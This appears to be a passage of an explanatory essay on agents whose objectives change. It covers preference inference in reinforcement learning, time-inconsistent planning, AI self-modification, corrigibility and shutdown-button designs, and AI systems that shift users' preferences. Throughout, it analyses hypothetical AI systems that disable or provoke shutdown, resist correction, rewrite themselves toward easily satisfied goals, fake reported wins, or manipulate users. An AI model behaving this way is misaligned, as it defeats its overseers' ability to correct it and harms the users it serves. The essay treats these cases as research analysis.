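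Cao and colleagues describe their selection step as the "envelope operator" of Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), but that operator does not have this problem. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* introduced it to train a single network that can act well under any weights. Given weights ω, the operator finds the candidate ω′ with the highest ω · V(s, ω′). The candidates correspond to different ways to behave, and the operator compares them all using ω, so the agent can reuse good behaviour it discovered under other weights. In the late queue, an agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would compare 8 with 5.2 and keep waiting.

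When the scoring weights vary too, the comparison depends on the units we use to measure each objective. If we double every fairness score in the example, the late scores become 16 for the first set of weights and 2.4 + 7 = 9.4 for the second, and the agent waits, even though nothing about the queue has changed. With fixed weights, we could undo the change of units by halving the weight on fairness, but an agent that searches for the best-scoring weights doesn't make this correction.

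The other update rules avoid the problem because their evidence does not depend on how easy an objective is to satisfy. The shop calculates the profit from each order with a fixed formula. Alice gets more weight when she forecasts the weather correctly, however hard she is to please. Yang and colleagues also let an agent infer a user's hidden weights, but from overall rewards that reflect those weights. In a simple case, a reply scores 10 for brevity and 2 for detail, and the user's overall rating is 8.4. If the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent would learn nothing by pretending that the user cared more about detail.

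Simply maximising the weighted return could make the weights oscillate or exploit temporary fluctuations. Cao and colleagues add three terms to the training to prevent this.

The first penalises beliefs that stray from a standard bell curve centred on equal weights. Suppose the agent has cut in, with returns of 4 for fairness and 10 for energy. With no restriction, the best-scoring weights would be 0 for fairness and 1 for energy. With this penalty, at the strength given in the paper's formula for the belief, the most favoured weights are about 0.16 and 0.84, so fairness still counts. But this protection weakens as the returns grow, and centring the curve on equal weights is itself an arbitrary choice.

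Another term rewards weights that point in the same direction as the returns. For returns of 4 and 10, the best match is 4/14 and 10/14, or about 0.29 and 0.71. This keeps the weight on fairness from vanishing, but it also gives larger weights to objectives with higher returns. Cao and colleagues say the term "discourages caring about objectives that are unattainable at the moment", which is close to the objection itself. The remaining term moves the network's prediction closer to the weights chosen in the selection step. This makes the agent more consistent, whether or not those weights were good.

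An agent can stop pursuing an impossible goal without ceasing to value it, like the bankrupt woman in Khan and Lespérance's example, whose goal of wealth stays on her list. This weakens one possible defence of the method, that people often do well to let go of what they cannot have. The defence also doesn't fit the queue agent, because fairness had come to require a greater sacrifice but was still possible if the agent waited. An AI system that can influence its user's preferences could similarly raise its score by making the user easier to please.

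### What the trials measured

Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly in two small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent queues for food and chooses at each step whether to wait or cut ahead. Cutting ahead uses energy and incurs a fairness penalty. Partway through, new people may arrive, the service may slow down, or the agent may lose energy. In the second, the agent has up to 200 steps to reach the opposite corner of a maze. Partway through, the time remaining may shrink by 30%, new hazards may appear, or each move may begin to use twice as much energy. The agent succeeds if it gets the food in the first world or reaches the corner in the second.

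They trained each agent from ten random starting points and tested it on 200 episodes each time. The comparison agents included one with fixed weights that emphasised progress and deadlines, one that changed its weights at random, one that followed a hand-written schedule of weights, and an "envelope" agent that received suitable weights for each event from outside. They also trained two agents on fixed rewards, one for average return under constant weights and the other for success alone. Another agent, the "dense oracle", was told about events and continuously adjusted its weights by hand-written rules.

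| Agent | Queue: success | Queue: return | Maze: success | Maze: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17.3% | −24.2 | 0% | −223.6 |
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | −4.2 | 1.1% | 16.2 |
| Envelope | 25.1% | −3.5 | Under 0.1% | 10.4 |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40.0% | 10.3 | 59.0% | 30.2 |
| Rewarded for return | 1.0% | 15.0 | Under 0.1% | 85.6 |
| Rewarded for success | 46.9% | −5.6 | 61.1% | −15.3 |
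| Dense oracle | 49.3% | 14.4 | 62.9% | 40.3 |

The method beat the ordinary comparison agents. In the queue it succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 25.1% for the best of them, and in the maze 59.0%, against 1.1%. In a harder simulation of a running cheetah, it succeeded 81.0% of the time, while an envelope agent succeeded 53.3% of the time and the dense oracle almost always did.

Some of the comparison agents were weak, however. In the queue, the agent with fixed weights succeeded less often than one that acted at random. The agent rewarded only for success succeeded more often than Dynamic Preference Inference in both worlds, although its objective never changed. The argument for Dynamic Preference Inference is that it did reasonably well on both success and return, while each agent with a fixed reward did badly on the measure it was not trained for. Cao and colleagues did not test an agent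 trained on a fixed mixture of success and return, which would be the natural comparison.

Removing any one of the method's three stabilising terms reduced the agent's rewards in the first eight steps after an event. Replacing the learning algorithm with Q-learning, a simpler one, cut the success rate to 29.1% in the queue and 42.9% in the maze. The agent also did much worse when it could see only the latest observation, because that gave it little sign of what had changed.

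In the queue, halving the strength of the term that aligns weights with returns lowered success from 40.0% to 30.4%, and doubling it lowered success to 36.9%. Halving the consistency term made little difference (38.6%), but doubling it lowered success to 35.9%. The alignment term therefore seems to help the agent get its food, but we can't tell from these results whether it leads the agent to neglect fairness. None of these tests removed the selection step, so they don't show how much of the success comes from choosing the best-scoring weights.

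Cao and colleagues also offer weak evidence that the inferred weights are meaningful. They measured how closely the weights aligned with the rewards the agent was receiving. The alignment was consistently positive for their agent and rose sharply after events, but it was negative for the random, hand-written and envelope agents. The evidence is weak because the training directly rewards alignment between weights and returns, and because an agent that valued only what it was doing well would also score highly.

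The success rate cannot settle the objection either. In the queue, it measures only whether the agent got food, so abandoning fairness doesn't lower it. The return includes the fairness penalty, but its weights stay the same whatever the agent currently values. Since both measures are fixed, the trials show that revising priorities can help an agent achieve a fixed end when conditions change. To find out whether the agent also lowers its standards, one could score each episode by the weights the agent held at the start, and count how often it cut in when waiting would still have got it the food.

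## What does an agent do when it foresees a change in its own objective?

The agent in the queue changed its weights without planning to, but people can often foresee such a change. Someone who sets an alarm for six knows that they will want to stay in bed when it rings, so they may put the clock across the room. An agent's response to a foreseen change depends on whether it correctly predicts its own later choices and on which objective it uses to judge them.

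### Three ways to plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans their consumption far ahead and can reconsider at any time. Even though the future turns out exactly as the person expected, the best plan in January may no longer be the best plan in March, because they give less weight to satisfactions that are further away, and those distances shrink as time passes. Shefrin (2025) explains that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time in ways like this.

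Suppose a person gives half weight to every cost and payoff that comes later than today. A task costs 6 on the day they do it and pays 8 the day after. Several days ahead, both are in the future, so the task is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 and the person intends to do it. On the day itself, the cost counts in full and the task is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2. They put it off until tomorrow, which makes it worth 1 again. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect". The agent that made a new harvest plan every morning also postponed its work forever, but only the end of its plan moved, whereas here the weights on costs and payoffs change too.

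The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem well suited to a person's concerns but together serve them badly. Plans conflict only when the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is. In Strotz's example, a person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. That reason is as strong in March as it is in August, so the preference causes no conflict.

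Even then, one kind of discounting is harmless. Strotz shows that a person will always confirm their earlier plans if and only if they discount at a constant rate, so that the weight on a payoff t days away is kᵗ for some fixed k. Suppose the person halves a payoff once for each day of delay. When the task is n days away, it is worth

0.5ⁿ × (0.5 × 8 − 6) = 0.5ⁿ × (−2).

This is negative however far away the task is, because delay changes the size of the value but not its sign. The person therefore never plans to do the task. If the reward were 14, the task would be worth 0.5ⁿ × 1, and the person would both plan to do it and do it.

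People who discount in any other way may fail to notice the conflict, bind themselves in advance, or plan around what they expect to do later. To see how these responses differ, suppose the person from the first example, who gives everything after today half weight, has to do a chore by Friday. The chore takes 6 units of effort on Wednesday, 8 on Thursday and 14 on Friday.

| Planner | Reasoning on Wednesday | Day of the chore | Cost |
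|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Thursday's cost counts as 4, which is less than 6, so wait | Friday | 14 |
| Binds itself | The same, but remove the choice to wait on Thursday | Thursday | 8 |
| Plans consistently | Waiting would lead to Friday, which counts as 7, so act now | Wednesday | 6 |

The naive planner intends to do the chore on Thursday. When Thursday comes, doing it at once would take 8 units of effort, while Friday's effort counts as only 7, so the planner waits again. The consistent planner foresees that it would not do the chore on Thursday, so it compares doing it on Wednesday with doing it on Friday.

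Strotz calls binding oneself "precommitment". With the original task, the person could give a friend a deposit of 4, which the friend keeps if the person doesn't do the task on the chosen day. On that day, doing the task is worth −2 and skipping it is worth −4, so the person does it and gets the deposit back. Strotz sees the same motive in people who join savings schemes with poor returns, and admits to taking a nine-month salary in twelve instalments despite the lost interest.

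The obvious drawback of precommitment is that it removes options. People are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also value flexibility. Strotz thinks this is why they do not bind themselves more often. Consistent planning keeps options open, but it can mean giving up on something worthwhile. Without a deadline or a friend to hold the deposit, the consistent planner realises that they will refuse the original task every day it comes up, and drops it from their plans. They no longer deceive themselves, but they never do the task, even though each day they would have liked to do it the next day.

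### The addict and the resolute chooser

In Strotz's model, time alone changes the objective. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond described a case in which the agent's own action changes it. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) presents this case as a choice among three outcomes: (a) taking a drug while it is harmless and then stopping, (b) taking it and becoming an addict, and (c) never taking it. Before starting, the person prefers a to c and c to b. Once they have started, addiction makes them prefer b to a.

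A naive person starts the drug intending to stop, but ends up addicted. A sophisticated person, Hammond's version of the consistent planner, foresees that they wouldn't stop, so they never start. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended another possibility, resolute choice. A resolute person plans to start the drug and then stop, and sticks to the plan even though they would by then rather continue.

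The main complaint against sophistication is that the resolute person gets the best outcome by their original preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He knows their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, and he reaches home with some humiliation. Each decision is sensible when he makes it. Yet by his original preferences, he would have done better to sail past unbound, and only his own later choice prevents that.

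The objection to resolute choice is that it is hard to see why anyone would carry out a resolution when they prefer, all things considered, not to. An addict may stop because they care about keeping their resolutions, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the addict is following their later preferences after all. Or the addict may be unable to break a resolution once they have made it, in which case they have precommitted by an act of will. Either way, the resolute chooser has something that the sophisticated one lacks, and the advice to be resolute is of little use to someone who does not already have it.

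McClennen's defence is more persuasive for attitudes to risk, where the person's tastes need not change. Hey and Lotito consider someone who prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. These preferences violate independence, like those of the writer who needed an expected meal. Suppose this person has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the certain £30 and the 80% gamble. They plan to gamble, because that plan gives them a 20% chance of £50, while planning to take the £30 gives them a 25% chance of £30. On reaching the choice, however, they want the certain £30. A resolute person can stick to the gamble because they still think the plan was right, and they don't also have to resist a craving, as an addict who stops does.

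Hey and Lotito used choices of this kind to test which type people are. Fifty students at the University of York worked through twelve decision trees with prizes of up to £150, and also bid for the right to play each one. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. The choices were gambles over money, so the results are weak evidence about addicts. They are also noisy, because people in experiments like this give a different answer to a repeated question roughly 25–35% of the time. Even so, they count against the common assumption in economic models that people with inconsistent preferences foresee their own choices and plan around them.

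### Which objective scores the future?

Unlike Ulysses, who cannot decide what he will want when he hears the sirens, a computer program might be able to choose its next objective directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical AI system that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the system can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens.

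Suppose the system expects to win six of its next ten games. After the change it would have no reason to look for good moves, and would win only one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate such a future:

| Agent | How it evaluates the next ten games | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
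| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how it will really play | 6 | 1 |
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and the realistic one does not. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident or damage itself in some other way.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, no plan scores higher than adopting the constant function and keeping it. For an ignorant agent, a plan has the same value whatever self-modification it includes. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but any policy it adopts will still choose the best actions by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains.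 Everitt and colleagues extend this result to agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Like the naive human planner, the ignorant agent wrongly assumes that its future self will carry out its present plan. The realistic agent, like the sophisticated planner, uses its later objective to predict what it will do and its present objective to judge the result. Nobody in Strotz's paper reasons like the hedonistic agent. A person who did would take the drug because, once addicted, they would be glad to have it. The queue agent did something similar when it adopted whichever weights gave it the highest score.

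In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain consider an agent with utility function U₁ and a plan that leads to outcome O, in which the agent will have utility function U₂. The agent can value the plan at U₁(O), which gives it a reason to resist any change to its objective, or at U₂(O), which gives it a reason to adopt an objective that is easy to satisfy. Neither suits a designer who wants the agent's objective to improve.

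Resistance is welcome when a bug in a chess interface causes the change. But designers make mistakes, and an agent that judges corrections by a mistaken objective will rate them badly. This can produce lock-in, in which an old objective stays in force after the reasons for it have gone. The diary program allowed people to cancel their requests only because it never evaluated whether to prevent cancellations. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might even disable its own ability to learn. If it learns what people value by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, each replacement counts as a loss under its current function.

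The theorem about realistic agents is also limited to changes to the utility function, and doesn't cover changes to the information the function receives. The chess player would leave its goal alone, but could still tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins that never happened.

### Compensating an agent for a change

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system would at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It would not deceive its programmers, would repair or report broken safety measures, and would build only corrigible successors.

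"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) simplifies the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has an ordinary utility function, U_N, for when they don't press the button, and another, U_S, that favours shutting down, for when they do. A good combination of the two would meet five requirements. The agent should shut down when the programmers press the button, should not prevent them from pressing it, and should not cause them to press it. Any successors it builds should also obey the button, and otherwise the agent should pursue U_N.

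Simply switching between the two functions works only if their scales match. Suppose the ordinary task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can disable the button, or it can behave so alarmingly that they press it with probability 0.9. Either action reduces the value of the ordinary task by 1.

| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
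|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 18.9 |

The agent disables the button if its utility for shutting down is too low, and tries to alarm its programmers if it is too high, which could be worse. In this example, it leaves the button alone for any value between 8 and 10.25. The range narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating. When the loss is 0.1, the range runs only from 9.8 to about 10.03. No fixed value stays in the range for long. If the agent won a lottery, its ordinary prospects would improve and it would again have a reason to prevent a shutdown.

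Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors of *Corrigibility*, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the compensation as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

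The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down properly if the button is pressed, because the compensation depends only on its first action and cannot affect its choice of the second. In principle, designers could replace U_S with a new objective and use the same formula to make the agent accept a change of goals.

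Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work, so the project is worth 99 with this feature and 100 without it. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they carry on. The compensation is 99 − 0 = 99 with the feature and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 without it. After a press, the agent therefore ends up with 0 + 99 = 99 if it included the feature and −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 if it left it out. Because the formula compensates it in full for the disaster, the agent leaves the feature out, however little work this saves and however great the danger.

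The other fault comes from the condition "not pressed". An indifferent agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. Now suppose the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that its programmers would press the button.

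Soares and colleagues suggest that the coin problem may be fixable by having the agent consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. They think the machinery problem is harder because the compensation creates it. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids that problem, but its agent acts as though it had false beliefs, so it can accept bad gambles.

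### Aiming at the limit of a process

Skalse and Shovelain want an agent that would seek out a revision to its objective, rather than just tolerate one as an indifferent agent does. Their design starts from a process that generates a sequence of utility functions, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each meant to improve on the last. The agent's goal is to maximise U∞, the limit of this sequence. As an illustration, they imagine computer emulations of human brains that spend years of simulated time working out what people value, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next round. The agent only has to estimate where this process would lead, using whatever evidence it can find, and does not have to run the process itself.

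Suppose a town has to choose between keeping an old avenue of trees and building a new road. Successive functions score the trees at 4, 7, 8.5 and 9.25, halving the distance to 10 each time, and score the road at 8 throughout. The road still scores higher under the second function, but the trees score higher in the limit. An agent that has recognised the pattern will keep the trees from the start. An agent that hasn't will want to find out more before it cuts anything down, because it can build the road later but cannot quickly replace the trees.

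For this agent, moving from U₂ to U₃ only changes its estimate of U∞, as when the cyclist learned that the friend had meant the other café. The agent therefore has no reason to protect its current estimate or to adopt an easy objective, because doing so would not change U∞.

The difficulty is choosing the process. If the scores for the trees alternated between 4 and 10 forever, they would have no limit and the agent would have no goal. A process can also converge on something terrible. An agent that has to maximise the limit of a bad process will resist attempts to replace that process with a better one, just as a realistic agent protects a bad utility function.

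Soares and colleagues raise this objection against the general idea of making an agent uncertain about its objective. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It will revise its view on that question, but it will resist being turned off when it starts drugging people.

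A reader commenting on Skalse and Shovelain's proposal objected that they had hidden the hardest part of the problem inside the process. Skalse and Shovelain had acknowledged that somebody would have to specify the process, but thought this might be easier than other approaches because the process never has to be practical to run. The reader also warned that an agent that knew too little about the limit might be too uncertain to do anything useful.

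Another problem is that the process has to contain everything needed to determine U∞, including facts about people that nobody has discovered yet. Skalse and Shovelain consider letting the process request new evidence, such as a survey. But the agent could then influence the answers, which would again give it an opportunity to make its objective easier to satisfy.

### Later designs for accepting correction

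More recent proposals mostly change what the agent wants instead of compensating it for a change. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that almost any final goal can give a capable AI system dangerous subgoals, such as acquiring more computing power, and explores giving the system the final goal of being shut down. Such a system has no reason to disable its shutdown button or to accumulate power for the distant future. But it is in the bottom row of the table above, because it gains by provoking its programmers into shutting it down. The proposal is therefore safest if the system can get shut down only by doing something its makers want, and not by frightening them.

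Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, proposes an agent that maximises expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions. If its makers are likely to give it a new goal next week, it already takes that goal into account in its plans, so it has less reason to stop them. This compromise between U₁(O) and U₂(O) has weaker forms of both their faults. The agent resists correction more when it gives more weight to its present function, and giving more weight to future ones increases what it gains by steering its makers towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

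Other researchers have given up the completeness axiom. Their agent ranks plans that end at the same time, but has no preference between a plan that ends next week and one that ends next year. With utility indifference, a small improvement in the longer plan would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. This agent would still have no such reason, because it doesn't compare the values of plans that end at different times. But an agent that doesn't care when it stops also has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken shutdown button, which Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to do. In early 2026, researchers still thought earlier proposals only partly met the five requirements.

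### Would advanced AI have a fixed goal to protect?

The worry that an agent will resist changes to its objective assumes that the objective is settled. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned this assumption in 2022, in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Nostalgebraist observed that much writing on AI risk takes for granted that a highly capable system will have a kind of wrapper, an outermost loop with one unchanging goal that decides how to use all the system's abilities. The system would rely on those abilities, rather than the wrapper, to solve difficult problems. A system whose final goal was to make paperclips might play excellent chess, but it would do so using a routine for winning at chess, because wanting paperclips gives no guidance about which chess move to make.

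It is unclear why the ability to reason and plan across many fields would need a wrapper. Humans have this ability, and their goals often change, sometimes with their approval. The theorem about realistic agents explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why evolution or training would produce such an agent. The answer matters because an AI system without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

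The usual reply is that an agent whose goals start out unstable has a reason to stabilise them. Suppose a gardening robot wants a lawn on odd days and a meadow on even days. Each day it digs up the previous day's work, and the result scores 1 out of 10 by either objective. Half a lawn and half a meadow would score 6 by both, so on any day the robot would do better to adopt that compromise permanently than to keep digging. By the current day's objective, it would do better still to make that objective permanent. If the robot gained the ability to rewrite itself on an odd day, it might therefore make the lawn its permanent objective. This is Strotz's precommitment, but much more binding than a deposit held by a friend.

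The reply is convincing for agents whose successive objectives undo each other's work, and which can foresee the conflict and bind themselves. The writer who alternates between wanting food and wanting to write is different, because neither objective undoes what the other achieved, and a writer who permanently kept only one would either starve or write nothing. Strotz's reason for caution also applies, since an agent unsure of what it will learn has a reason not to make its present objective permanent.

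It is still unclear how strong the pull towards stability is in practice. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's post expects it to be tiny compared with the influence of the goals people deliberately specify, because what AI systems learn depends heavily on their training data. Evidence from people also suggests that the pull is weak, since Hey and Lotito's students rarely planned around their own inconsistency, let alone removed it. But people cannot rewrite their preferences at will, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent with that ability would do.

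*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that there is a substantial probability that an advanced AI's aims will change fundamentally during its lifetime. Designers would then have to concentrate on the update rule f, the function that guides those changes, so that the aims settle into an equilibrium compatible with human values. But a well-chosen f would help only if the agent left it alone. A realistic agent that could edit its own update rule would replace it with one that always returned its present objective, unless that objective already included a reason to keep learning.

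Early signs suggest that AI models can think about this kind of change. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model it studied sometimes considered how training would shape later models.

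## Which of the successive objectives should judge the outcome?

An AI system can also change the objective of the person it serves. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it serves an objective that Alice no longer has. If it agrees, it makes her first instruction pointless, because she gave it to prevent this.

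Suppose the assistant's makers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It then ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### A decision problem with a changing person

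Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem like the cyclist's, with a single reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. The cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how they rate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system chooses the actions, and the transition function

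T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of reaching state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a in s and θ. So θ is a fluent objective, and its update rule is part of T.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different reward function. At breakfast, Alice has views about what she should eat at midnight, regardless of what she will want by then. Including θ in the state, as with the writer's hunger, would not tell us which of her views to use.

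A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all the steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. An objective can change without creating this ambiguity. If Alice came to worry more about salt than sugar, and one diet was lowest in both, the same policy would still be best.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

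In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. He has two reward functions:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracist Bob wants to see it at every step, even when he is back to his original self. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

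If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories three times, he is his original self for the first step and a conspiracy theorist for the other two. The total depends on which Bob scores each step:

| Who scores each step | Show them three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

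The system should convert Bob according to the first and last of these measures, but leave him alone according to his initial objective. The final objective is the most permissive, because it favours converting him even when the problem lasts only one step. The converted Bob values that step at 100, whereas an unconverted Bob values inaction at 10.

The initial objective protects Bob here only because he did not start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the best policy by that objective would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped being one, the system would convert him back, however much he objected. This is a case of lock-in. Asking Bob for new ratings every month might not help, because the system would have kept him asking for more of the same.

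### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and score −10 at every step he remains one.

An assistant that scores outcomes by Derek's initial objective should push him into poetry and keep him there. He would then be unhappy indefinitely, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Scoring everything by people's initial objectives can also give a system a reason to change them, though designers might hope it wouldn't. Derek's initial objective is to become a poet, and becoming one changes what he wants.

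The final objective does no better. Its best policy is to encourage Derek at every step except the last. Without encouragement on that step, he stops writing and his ambition returns, so he looks back with approval on years he disliked living through. An assistant that always served his current objective would encourage him while he was ambitious, stop once he was unhappy, and start again when his ambition returned.

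The order of the objectives is a poor guide to which one deserves trust. Alice's first request might have come from careful thought about her health, or from panic after reading a misleading article. Her later request might come from a craving, or from a reasonable response to good test results. Bob needs protection from his final objective, but someone who starts therapy endorsing harmful patterns of thought needs a therapist who doesn't simply serve their initial objective.

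Good test results would change only Alice's estimate of what her health requires, and both Alices would agree once they had the same information. Reward functions learned from people's ratings can hide this because, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out, they tend to mix people's ends with the means to those ends.

### Would a shorter horizon prevent bad influence?

If Bob scores each step as it happens, converting him loses 110 points at the first step, because he scores it −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 points at every later step, because he scores those 100 instead of 10. With a horizon of two steps, the system should leave Bob alone (20 points against 0), and with three or more it should convert him. Even if original Bob scored the conspiracy theories at −10,000, the system would convert him once its horizon reached 113 steps.

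Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for finite, deterministic problems in which the person has two possible reward functions and cannot go back after switching to the second. The person scores each step by the reward function they have at the time. Let r₁ be the best average reward per step that any policy can sustain without the switch, and r₂ an average that some policy can sustain after it. If r₂ is greater than r₁, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy with the highest total reward causes the switch.

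The proof compares a one-off loss with a lasting gain. Reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss is limited, but the advantage of r₂ over r₁ grows with the horizon. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can switch back, though the arithmetic is the same.

A short horizon can therefore remove the incentive to influence someone and prevent a system from discovering methods of influence that take many steps. But it may also hide the harm that influence does, as with clickbait.

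To put illustrative numbers on the paper's example, suppose a trusting reader scores a news story at 5 and clickbait at 8. Clickbait disillusions the reader, who then scores news at 2 and clickbait at 1. A feed that maximizes only the next score chooses clickbait. Over three steps, clickbait alone totals 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 and news alone totals 15. The best plan is two news stories followed by clickbait, which totals 18, because the loss of trust comes too late to lower any of the three scores.

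According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a system learn how to make its users addicted.

Some kinds of influence are worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructions, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then brings 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction brings 1 point per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

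It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A video service might choose each recommendation separately, but base the choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching. If the service keeps retraining its predictions on the results, its choices will, under idealised conditions, approach those of a system that plans over the whole session.

### Eight criteria

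Since no horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a course of events when the person's objective can change. One of their test cases is Diana, the tired user an AI personal trainer can nudge into exercising. Her scores are the same as Bob's. When tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, but when energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100.

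| Criterion | What the system maximises | Appeal | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of rewards, with each step scored by the person's objective at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | It converts Bob |
| Final | The sum of rewards, with every step scored by the person's last objective | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
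| Initial | The sum of rewards, with every step scored by the person's first objective | It seems to remove any reason to change the person | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | The sum of rewards, with each step scored by the objectives the person might have had by then without the system, weighted by their probabilities | It leaves room for people to develop | It makes Derek a poet and serves clickbait |
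| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, using only policies under which the person's objectives develop as they would without the system | It rules out influence | It rules out helpful influence too, such as teaching or therapy |
| Myopic | The reward for the next step alone, scored by the person's current objective | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | It serves clickbait |
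| Privileged | The sum of rewards, with every step scored by one objective that the designer considers correct | It works if the designer chooses well | Choosing Derek's ambition makes him unhappy |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: by every objective the person could reach, the policy must be at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may improve on it by one objective without being worse by another | No version of the person should regret that the system exists | Often only inaction qualifies, as with Diana |

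The best policy under the privileged criterion depends on the designer's choice. For the other seven, the paper gives these results:

| Criterion | Bob or Diana | Derek | Reader of the news feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
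| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait while the reader is trusting |
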